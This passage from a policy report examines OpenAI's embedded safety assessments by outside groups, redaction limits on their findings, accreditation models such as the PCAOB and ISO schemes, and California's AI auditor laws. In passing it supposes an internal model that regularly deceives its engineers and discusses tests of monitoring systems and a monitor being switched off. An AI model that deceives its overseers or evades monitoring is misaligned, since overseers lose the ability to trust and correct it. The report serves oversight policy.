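METR plans two assessments. In one, it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results on tasks it attempts. According to the announcement quoted by Mowshowitz, METR will set its own priorities within the chosen run and decide how to search it. It can sample checkpoints and read OpenAI's monitoring records. The other assessment would again test the monitoring system, but METR and OpenAI had only a preliminary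 agreement on it.

METR has considerable freedom over its methods, but only within a training run and access limits agreed with OpenAI. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that the scope was "less expansive" than METR's October proposal. This admission helps readers compare what METR asked for with what it got.

Goodfire's researchers will monitor OpenAI's training runs and help find and fix faults in its models. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz reasonably says this looks like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it is mostly supplementation, so it could make OpenAI's models safer without giving the public an independent assessment of them.

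According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the offer down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But if its owners might reconsider, they would have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

### Whether OpenAI can suppress a bad finding

Press accounts describe OpenAI's power over the results differently. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, and concludes that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on so much. UA.News lists the same three grounds but adds that OpenAI agreed not to conceal data merely because it was unfavourable. Boise State Public Radio says only that assessors can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information.

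Assessors' announcements show that control over access and publication depends on the assessor. Apollo's statement, quoted by Mowshowitz, rules out redactions made "simply because a finding is unfavorable". OpenAI may still ask to remove confidential evidence behind a finding, but Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo could therefore report that a safeguard had failed but might be unable to publish the supporting evidence.

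This promise will be difficult to enforce because it concerns OpenAI's motive. Almost everything an embedded assessor learns is confidential, so a company that wants to hide an embarrassing passage can usually point to a trade secret in it. Apollo's right to describe the effect of each gap is therefore a stronger protection than the promise.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but its announcement contains no similar ban, and "other non-public information" could cover nearly anything it sees. Transluce also can't publish any result, however serious, about a model that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that such a model regularly deceived the company's engineers, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would know, but the public wouldn't. The rule also covers favourable results, so OpenAI can't use it to publicise only those. But models can be dangerous before release,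 as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This is a sensible precaution, since an engineer may be mistaken or may repeat a rumour. But if an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ordered her to skip a test, and the manager is the only other witness, the public may never read about it. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement and explain how this limits its conclusions.

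OpenAI therefore can't openly order either assessor to change a failing verdict to a pass. But it can make a bad verdict less convincing by removing evidence, and in Transluce's case it can keep some results from the public. Both agreements describe OpenAI as "requesting" redactions, which leaves unclear what happens if an assessor refuses. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes, employee statements and publication. The process it describes for Transluce ends with a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may be fairer than a product manager but is not an outside body.

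### Less access than an employee has

Critics said the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which may well discourage employees with serious complaints from speaking up.

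Von Arx also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. Messages can show what people thought before they knew an outsider would ask. For example, a test report may state that ten attempts were enough, while the messages show that two engineers wanted fifty and ran out of time. Formal documents often leave out such disagreements, but an adequacy review depends on knowing about them.

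Korbak called Altman's statement "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have employee-level access, rather than being hired for a specific job. Mowshowitz was more positive about the agreements themselves. He welcomed OpenAI having voluntarily commissioned valuable work from credible assessors, and hoped the pilots would lead to something closer to the original pledge.

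OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It told Boise State Public Radio that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and had a process for obtaining statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that the company's researchers use.

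Transluce's access may well be deep in places, and outside evaluators rarely see so much of a developer's training records. But the critics are right that it falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI doesn't claim otherwise in its reply. The lack of standards could explain a modest first attempt, but there were also no standards when Altman made his promise.

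On the scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues, the agreements seem to go beyond AAL-1 in depth of evidence but not in breadth. AAL-2 calls for a more holistic view of the company's risks, but each of these assessors has a limited question about alignment or monitoring. None is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its safety framework as a whole, so favourable reports from all four would not establish that it does.

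Employee-level access wouldn't be enough by itself, because employees usually can't publish what they see. An assessor with that access but no right to publish might help the company without informing the public. A narrower assessment with a firm right to publish could be more useful to people outside the company.

### Keeping secrets without controlling conclusions

Developers have good reasons to keep some things confidential. A report that explains how to disable a safeguard could help an attacker, and details of a training method could save a competitor months of work. CNA mentions a Reuters report that AI companies fear embedded evaluators could carry such information to rivals.

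None of these reasons entitles a developer to change the assessor's conclusions. A contract could limit redactions to a short list of grounds, such as security, trade secrets and personal privacy, and require the developer to name the ground each time. It would bar the developer from redacting the verdict, the assessor's confidence in it or the list of what the assessor couldn't examine. For example, the sentence "The safeguard failed our test" should stay in the report even if the description of the test has to be removed.

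A public record of redactions would show readers how much they were missing. In an invented example, it might contain these entries:

| What the developer wanted to remove | Ground | Effect on the report |
|---|---|---|
| The steps for switching off a monitor | Security | Small, because the report still says that the monitor failed |
| The number of attempts in a biological weapons test | Trade secret | Large, because readers can't judge whether the test was hard enough |
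| A manager's decision to skip a required test | None that the assessor accepts | The public wouldn't know that the developer had broken its framework |

Readers can tell little about the importance of redactions from their number, since one missing figure can matter more than ten missing pages. The assessor should therefore write the column on effects, and the developer shouldn't be able to edit it. If even describing a redaction would reveal too much, the assessor could at first give only the ground for it, then publish the rest once the developer had fixed the flaw.

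Someone outside the developer should settle disputes like the third one. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report while the public reads a summary or redacted version. A regulator with both versions could compare them and ask why a passage was removed. It would need to keep the full version secure, though, because a government office holding several developers' reports would attract spies.

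For especially sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues propose letting only part of the audit team read it, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Those members could then tell the rest of the team whether the material supports the developer's claim. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarise the material so that auditors never see the original. The Hugging Face investigators' trouble with AI agents is a reason for caution about such summaries, and an assessor should at least be able to compare a random sample of them with the originals.

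Developers also need a chance to correct factual errors before publication, since an assessor may have misread a log or confused two versions of a model. To stop corrections from becoming negotiations over tone, the developer could submit them in writing by a fixed date, and the assessor could publish each one it accepted. If the developer did not reply by then, the assessor would be free to publish its report.

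Publication delays for fixing security flaws should also have a time limit. If the limit were 45 days, for example, a developer could repair a broken monitor before attackers read about it, but couldn't work slowly to delay the report until after a major product launch. Assessors could publish findings about past conduct without waiting for the fixes.

A record of redactions doesn't show what an assessor left out to avoid an argument. The assessor could address this by depositing its draft with an outside body before the developer reads it. If a serious finding in the draft was missing from both the final report and the record, that body could ask both sides why. The assessor could also respond to pressure from the developer by pointing out that the outside body already has the original.

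## How independent accreditation works

An assessor backed by an outside authority can more easily resist pressure from a developer. In many industries that authority is an accreditor, so outsiders do not have to judge each assessor themselves.

### A chain with four links

Suppose a paper mill wants to convince foreign customers that it manages its pollution properly. The usual system has four links:

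1. A standard sets out what the mill must do. ISO 14001, for example, covers environmental management.
2. A certifier, usually a private firm, visits the mill and issues a certificate if the mill meets the standard.
3. An accreditor checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. Its authority generally comes from a government.
4. Under an international agreement, accreditors check one another and accept one another's approvals.

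The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) used to run the agreement that covers certifiers. The agreement lets customers rely on a certifier they have never heard of. According to IAF's *Policies and Procedures for a MLA* (2023), a certificate from an accredited certifier can be recognized worldwide.

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC write the rules for accreditors and certifiers. ISO/IEC 17011 applies to accreditors. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to firms that certify management systems, which are the policies and procedures a company uses to run part of its business. ISO/IEC 17065 applies to firms that certify products, processes and services. A management-system certificate might confirm that an AI developer has a procedure for testing its models and follows it, while a product certificate might confirm that one model passed a particular test.

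Accreditors evaluate one another because no higher body oversees them. An accreditor could join the agreement only after a team had evaluated it, according to IAF's *Peer Evaluation Activities*. IAF (2023) describes evaluations of both individual accreditors and the regional groups they belong to. BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* reports that a new organisation of that name took over from IAF and ILAC, IAF's counterpart for laboratories, on January 1, 2026. ILAC says the regional groups will continue to support peer evaluations.

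The top of the chain therefore relies on peer review again, with accreditors evaluating one another. They have some reason to be strict, because a careless accreditor makes everyone's certificates less credible. But each also wants other countries to accept its approvals, so it may hesitate to offend the peers who will evaluate it next. The risk of leniency is smaller than in a consortium of AI developers, since accreditors don't compete with the companies being assessed. However, peers could probably tell only whether an AI accreditor followed the general rules, not whether it understood AI.

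### What the rules demand on impartiality

ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2017), the text of ISO/IEC 17011, sets demanding rules for accreditors. An accreditor can't certify companies itself or sell consultancy, and no other organisation may have the power to approve its decisions. Its staff must disclose potential conflicts of interest. It must involve interested parties in protecting its impartiality without letting any one of them dominate. If it can't reduce a risk to its impartiality to an acceptable level, it must not grant accreditation.

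An accreditor can't reject a certifier because the certifier is small or because many others are already accredited. Applied to AI, this rule would stop established assessors from using accreditation to shut out newcomers. It would also stop the accreditor from limiting the number of assessors if competition made them more lenient, as competition may have done with credit-rating agencies.

Certifiers pay the accreditor's fees, so an accreditor loses income if it withdraws its approval from a large certifier. This gives it much the same conflict of interest as an assessor paid by a developer. Accreditors must describe their sources of income and manage any risk their finances create, but they may still charge the certifiers they judge.

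Companies generally choose and pay their own certifiers. ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises this income as a potential threat to impartiality but leaves certifiers to manage that threat. ISO/IEC 17065 requires the certifier to have an enforceable agreement with its client, as quoted in a checklist from IECEx, a certification system for equipment used in explosive atmospheres. Neither standard requires anyone other than the client to choose the certifier.

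Italy's accreditor, ACCREDIA (2019), issued guidance on which conflicts a certifier of management systems may have:

| Situation | ACCREDIA's position |
|---|---|
| The certifier advises companies on their management systems | Unacceptable |
| The certifier has carried out a company's internal audits | It must wait two years before certifying that company |
| The certifier owns shares in a company it certifies | Unacceptable, unless it bought an insignificant amount on the stock market |
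| The certifier depends on one client | Acceptable if the certifier manages the risk |
| The certifier's members are trade associations | Acceptable if the certifier manages the risk |

This guidance is much stricter about advice than about money. An AI assessor that earned all its income from OpenAI could comply, although ACCREDIA would watch it more closely. An assessor that belonged to an industry consortium could also comply, so accreditation doesn't necessarily keep the industry out of its own assessments.

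European Accreditation (2021), the association of European accreditors, applies the ban on advice to any organisation that a certifier controls. But the ban covers only advice on management systems, so it might not apply to a firm like Accenture, which helps Anthropic sell its tools. An AI accreditor would need its own rule to bar firms from assessing a developer while helping it sell its tools.

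### What an accreditor can see

Under ISO/IEC 17011, a certifier must give its accreditor access to its offices, records and staff, and let the accreditor watch it assess a client. The certifier's contracts must also require clients to admit the accreditor. If AI assessors worked under these rules, a developer would have to admit the accreditor's staff as well as the assessor's, and might worry that either would leak its secrets.

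Financial ties are harder to check. ACCREDIA's staff can read a certifier's balance sheet and invoices but can't carry out a full financial audit. ACCREDIA concedes that it is "almost impossible" to learn from these accounts whether a certifier has sold certain other services to its clients, and it rates its checks on shareholdings as not very effective. An accreditor therefore depends a good deal on what the certifier declares.

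Judging an individual verdict is harder still. In the following example, an accreditor examines an assessor that has approved a developer's biological weapons test.

| Question | What the accreditor can do | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Are the assessor's staff competent? | Check their qualifications and watch them work | Less experienced staff did most of the review |
| Does the assessor have a sound method? | Read its procedures and some of its files | Staff took shortcuts that nobody wrote down |
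| Does the assessor have conflicts of interest? | Read its declarations and accounts | The lead assessor hopes for a job at the developer |
| Was the verdict honest? | Compare the report with the evidence on file | The assessor never asked for the most damaging evidence |

To find the missing evidence, someone would have to repeat at least part of the assessment with the same access to the developer as the original assessor. Pollution auditors in Gujarat held certificates that the regulator could withdraw, yet many reported false readings until engineers began to repeat the auditors' measurements.

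Accreditation of a certifier is also easy to mistake for approval of what it certifies. Certifiers may not suggest that their accreditor has approved a client's product or management system. If an accredited assessor judged a developer's safeguards adequate, the developer could truthfully advertise that verdict, but not claim that the accreditor agreed.

### The US accounting oversight board

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal, goes further than an ordinary accreditor because it examines finished audits. Firms must register with it before they can audit companies listed in the United States, and it can fine them or take away their registration.

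The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and firms with fewer at least once every three years, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). The law also requires it to publish a report on each inspection, although some findings about firms' quality control stay confidential.

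Inspectors record a deficiency if the auditor didn't have enough evidence for its opinion. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) cautions that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts are wrong. Similarly, an AI model could be safe even if its assessor didn't have enough evidence to say so.

The PCAOB's funding protects it from the firms it inspects. It collects a compulsory fee from listed companies and from broker-dealers, which trade securities. The fee totals $306 million for 2026, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*. An audit firm that dislikes its inspection report can't cut off the board's money the way the accountants' association cut off the old oversight board's in 2000. But the SEC, the US markets regulator, can, because it must approve the board's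 budget and fee. It approved the 2026 budget and fee in January, in its *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026).

### Whether inspections improve audits

Inspectors have recently found far fewer deficiencies. The table shows the share of inspected audits with at least one serious deficiency, by year of inspection. The figures come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

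| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The board inspected 64 audits at each of the Big Four in 2025. It chose most of them because they looked risky, so these rates are probably higher than the rates across all audits. Auditors of brokerage firms did much worse. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025.

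The firms may have become better at auditing. EY told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from investing $1 billion in technology and talent. But the rates would also fall if inspectors became more lenient, and the essay on the CLS Blue Sky Blog argues this is a real possibility. It puts the odds of the Big Four improving so much between 2024 and 2025 by luck alone at about 1 in 14,000. If the earlier trend had continued, their combined rate would have been between 14% and 17%, not 8%.

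The author also finds the dates on the reports suspicious. All four of the previous year's reports had the same date, but this time the dates ranged from May 21 to July 22. A firm can ask the board to change a draft report, and can then ask the SEC to review the board's final findings. The spread could mean that some firms got findings removed. The author admits this is speculation, and the law keeps the process confidential, so the board may be unable to offer a better explanation even if it has one.

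The calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the change could come from better audits, milder inspectors or a change in which audits they picked. The rates have also moved quickly before. The Big Four's combined rate was 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, and more than doubled by 2022. It seems unlikely that their audits became twice as bad in two years. An AI accreditor could make its own figures easier to interpret by choosing part of its sample at random each year and publishing how many of its inspectors' findings its board removed.

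Comparing audit firms that the board could inspect with firms it couldn't gives better evidence of the effect of inspections. Some foreign governments kept the board's inspectors out, even though auditors there worked for companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found that foreign auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weak financial controls. Countries that admit US inspectors may differ from others in ways that also affect audits, but the result fits Löhlein's broader review, which linked inspections to better audits.

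### An inspector under political pressure

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision. The board's chair left that July, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman (Ellis, 2026, *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms*). The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members.

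The board also cut the salaries of its chair and members by roughly half and planned to reduce its staff from 864 to 817 during 2026. In 2025 it brought 37 disciplinary actions and imposed about $17.6 million in penalties, half as much as the year before (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026). In August 2026 it planned to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

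These changes show how much a body that is independent of the profession can still depend on the government of the day. The board still has hundreds of staff and a compulsory source of income, and in November it set up five specialised enforcement units, according to *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026).

The board's new approach to inspections may matter more than the cuts. Its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' quality control systems, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. A good inspection of a firm's system could reveal why the same mistake keeps happening, which a handful of files might not. But Arthur Andersen passed a review of its quality control system just as the Enron scandal broke. The fewer files inspectors read, the more the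 board will resemble an ordinary accreditor, which can confirm that a firm has good procedures but knows little about the firm's verdicts.

In June 2026 the board also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control systems, as reported in Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. If inspectors rely more on these systems, an independent opinion on whether they work becomes more valuable.

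### The PIP breast implants

A certifier can also check a company's system for years without noticing that the company's product is dangerous. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants around the world. To sell them in the EU, it needed approval from a "notified body", a private certifier that a national authority has designated. Designation serves much the same purpose as accreditation. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier.

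For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. Common estimates are that about 300,000 women had received PIP implants by then. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

TÜV Rheinland's job was to assess PIP's quality system and design documents. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the certifier visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In that time it never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The case began when a German patient sued for €40,000. The patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone.

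The court held that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. But a certifier that looked only at what the manufacturer showed it was unlikely to find such evidence.

The Court of Justice left the question of when a certifier must compensate patients to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected the patient's claim later in 2017, but in 2020 it accepted that certifiers could in principle be liable to patients. The Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintained that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it.

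An AI developer could similarly deceive an assessor by testing one version of a model and releasing another. To detect this, the assessor would need to compare the two versions, preferably without warning the developer.

The EU tightened its rules in 2013 and again in its Medical Device Regulation of 2017. A national authority that wants to designate a certifier must now work with experts from the European Commission and other member states, which makes it harder for one lenient authority to approve a weak certifier. Certifiers of higher-risk devices must visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their products. Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers, but they can't apply to two at once for the same assessment, and must disclose whether another certifier has turned them down.

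These rules deal with several of the failures at PIP, but they made certifiers scarcer. Too few qualified in time to handle all the devices that needed new certificates, and in 2023 the EU gave many manufacturers several more years to get them. An AI accreditor that set high standards immediately could face a similar shortage of qualified assessors.

Making assessors liable for mistakes could also reduce their number. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI assessors have far less money than developers and might refuse to assess the most dangerous systems if one lawsuit could ruin them. They suggest carefully limited legal protection for assessors who follow established good practice. This protection shouldn't leave victims with nobody to sue, so an assessor that ignored obvious signs of deception would remain liable.

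### What AI lacks

An accredited certifier needs a standard to certify against. The closest one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It covers the management system a company uses to develop or use AI responsibly. For example, the company must assign responsibilities, assess risks, consider how its systems affect people and keep improving its procedures. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that an accredited certifier had found it met the standard.

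A certificate of this kind provides little information about catastrophic risk. A developer that relied on a quiz of textbook biology questions might well earn one if it had a written procedure for the quiz, a manager responsible for it and complete records of the results. The certifier would have no agreed basis for objecting, because ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify how hard such a test should be or how much help with a weapon is too much.

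A tougher standard would be difficult to write. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there are no technical standards for testing the most dangerous capabilities, which makes assessors' results hard to compare. Brundage and colleagues add that standards usually take years to revise, while AI can change within months. Developers might also learn to satisfy a detailed standard without becoming safer. Brundage and colleagues recommend setting lasting goals and letting assessors change their practices as the technology changes.

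A standard could require a developer to show that its test would detect a model able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Assessors could then replace a set of questions once models had learned the answers. But a requirement this broad leaves more to the assessor's judgement, so the accreditor would have to be able to judge whether an assessor had applied the standard well.

The Frontier Model Forum also says that few organisations can assess the most capable models rigorously and securely. Accreditation could show customers which ones are qualified, but it wouldn't by itself create more of them. Existing accreditors would also have to learn about AI. ISO/IEC 17011 requires an accreditor to consider its own competence before it opens a new scheme, and lets it bring in technical experts. But it would be hiring from the same small group of experts that assessors and developers hire from,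 so each expert it hired would leave one fewer to assess developers.

### Proposals for an AI accreditor

Brundage and colleagues propose two new institutions, one of which is an accreditation programme with several tiers. At the lowest tier, assessors would show that they understood AI systems, auditing methods and ethics. They could then earn endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or alignment (whether an AI system pursues the goals its developer intends). An organisation could gain accreditation if it had enough qualified staff and good quality control.

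Specialised endorsements would help with the shortage, because an expert on biological weapons wouldn't have to master cybersecurity too. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit. The programme could also train university researchers, who have many of the necessary skills and fewer ties to developers than former employees do. A team of specialists would still need someone to notice risks that fall between their fields.

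Brundage and colleagues want the "AI evaluation ecosystem" to set up this programme, which would presumably give assessors a large role in writing their own entry requirements. That may be the quickest way to start, but it creates the same conflict of interest as AEF-1, and assessors might hesitate to expel an organisation they often work with. Outsiders should at least decide whether to grant or withdraw accreditation, as they do when INPO, the nuclear industry's consortium, approves training programmes.

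The other institution is an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit, so it could pay more than a government agency and compete for experts. A government would approve its standards. It would examine assessors' work, withdraw accreditation from bad ones, and either fine those that seriously broke the rules or refer them to the authorities.

An accreditor could examine assessors' verdicts as well as their procedures. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a separate auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first, and measuring whether assessors given the same evidence reach similar conclusions. If five assessors read the same results from a biological weapons test, and four found the test too easy while one approved it, the accreditor would have good reason to look at the fifth assessor's other work. Agreement would be less informative, because five assessors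 with similar training could all miss the same flaw.

Brundage and colleagues anticipate that governments, developers or auditors might gain too much influence over the body, so they want it to have several sources of funding and many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could share the power to appoint and remove board members. The SEC alone was able to replace most of the PCAOB's board, but no single government could do this if five governments each appointed two members of a ten-member board.

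Sharing control would make the accreditor harder to capture, but a government could still refuse to recognise its decisions. A government could also keep the accreditor's inspectors away from developers in its country, much as some governments kept out the PCAOB's inspectors.

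## Laws and proposals for licensing AI assessors

California has begun to set up a body to accredit AI assessors, and a draft bill in Congress would create a national one. Other schemes require less of assessors. A register admits anyone who supplies the required information, without first testing their competence, and some laws only require the developer to find an assessor.

The table compares five schemes. SB 813 and AB 1405 are California laws, and SB 315 comes from Illinois. Developers can choose to follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Great American AI Act is a draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026. Under all five, the developer would normally choose and pay its own assessor.

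| Question | SB 813 | AB 1405 | SB 315 | EU code | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does it treat assessors? | Accredits them | Registers them | Leaves the choice to the developer | Leaves the choice to the developer, within criteria | Accredits them |
| Must developers hire one? | No | No | Yes, every year | Signatories must, with two exceptions | Yes, twice a year |
| Which ties does it address? | Operational or management dependence, and fees tied to the result | Interests likely to impair independence, reviewing one's own work, some recent jobs | Auditors must disclose conflicts | Financial, operational or management dependence | The licensing body would decide |
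| What does the public learn about a developer? | Nothing | Nothing | A summary from the developer | Sometimes a summary | Only combined findings |
| Who can withdraw approval? | A state agency | A state agency | There is no approval | There is no approval | The licensing body |

### California's accreditation law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on September 9, 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate some AI auditors as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). An IVO must have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing how to measure them.

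The law gives the agency until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom soon ordered the agency to publish them by May 1, 2027, as Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff and manage conflicts of interest.

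An IVO can accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but not fees that depend on the result. It should also have no "operational or management dependence" on that company. METR takes no fees from developers, but it uses their free tokens and needs their cooperation to study unreleased models. If the agency counts that as operational dependence, it could exclude one of the most experienced assessors; otherwise, the rule won't cover the main way developers can put pressure on METR.

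The law has much more detail on assessors than on what they should demand of developers. An earlier version would have set up a seven-member commission to write standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). These would have included a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard covering, among other things, whether a system's risks were acceptable given its purpose and the harm it could do. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't have the expertise to judge AI in every industry from healthcare to transport.

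The final version has no commission, and it directs the agency to look at existing standards instead of writing its own safety standards. California could confirm that an assessor is competent to judge a biological weapons test without setting how hard the test should be. Accreditation bodies usually approve certifiers after someone has written the standard they certify against.

AI companies will have some influence over the standards California chooses, because the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This is a sensible use of peers, since the engineers can explain which tests a model could easily beat, but they don't get to judge a competitor. They could still steer the agency towards standards their own companies already meet. Such steering should be easier to notice because the agency has to report the groups' findings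 to the legislature.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. It has to consider conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things. The list doesn't include leniency, though the agency could treat repeated leniency as conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's objectivity. To detect leniency, the agency would need to see the evidence behind the IVO's verdicts, and the law doesn't require developers to provide it.

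Under SB 813, each IVO would send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and on any relevant changes in its governance or funding. If the IVO redacted anything, any published version would have to describe what kind of information was missing and why, as far as security and confidentiality allow. The IVO would have to keep the unredacted report for five years. These are good rules, but they apply to reports about the assessor. If an IVO found that a developer had broken its safety framework, SB 813 would not require anyone to tell the public.

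### California's register of auditors

From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 53 already requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a review of whether a developer follows its framework would probably count. An organisation that only tested a model's ability to help with biological weapons might not have to register.

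To register, an auditor gives the state its business details, a description of its services, its procedures and any certifications it holds, though none are required. The law requires audit teams to have the necessary skills, but the state doesn't check this before it issues a registration number. The auditor must then display the number on its advertisements. Customers may mistake the number for a sign of quality, even though the state's website will say that registration isn't an endorsement.

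The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. An auditor can't review a system or process that it helped design. It can't staff an audit with anyone who worked on the same subject for the developer in the previous 12 months. Nobody can negotiate for a job with the developer while working on its audit.

An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The final law dropped this rule, so an auditor can ask a developer for a job days after submitting a favourable report on it. This was probably the better of the two waiting periods to keep, since the field would lose less expertise under it.

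Licensed accountants have to register, but the state treats them as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. The state's accountancy board, rather than the agency, investigates complaints against them. Accountants' rules on independence are detailed but mainly designed for financial audits. They may offer little guidance on a firm that needs a developer's permission to study its next model.

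The auditor must give the developer a signed report. It must cover the results, whether the developer followed the internal safety standards within the audit's scope, and any important evidence the auditor couldn't see. If a developer refused to share the raw results of a biological weapons test, the report would have to say so. The law doesn't require the report to be published, so the developer may be its only reader. The auditor must keep its supporting documents for at least ten years.

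Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and auditors can't punish their own employees for doing so. The agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem, and can refer the case to the state's attorney general.

### Why California didn't require audits

Neither law requires developers to hire an assessor, but SB 813 gives them one new reason to, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) points out. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can take into account that the developer had an audit that followed a recognised standard. The audit doesn't settle the case, so the plaintiff's lawyers can argue that it was too lenient. A developer that expects to be sued therefore has some reason to choose a credible assessor.

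California's legislators tried several times to make audits compulsory. A draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety policies, and to send the results to the attorney general. Legislators removed that requirement before the bill became law.

Business groups have opposed much of this legislation. The Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations wrote in a letter against AB 1405 that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards and resources. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of rules on who could do them and how. The trade associations had a point, but the argument that every detail must be settled first also benefits companies that would rather not be audited.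 SB 813 and AB 1405 should gradually weaken this objection.

Fathom, the nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, sponsored SB 813. The bill had support from several AI safety groups, the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network, and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who authored AB 1405, is worried about evaluators' contracts with AI companies. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She wondered what they were leaving out of their reports to keep their access and contracts.

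Her own law does little about this. It doesn't treat reasonable pay for an audit as a conflict of interest by itself, and it gives an auditor no right to return after a harsh report. It deals with shares, jobs and self-review, which are easier to regulate.

### What California's experts recommended

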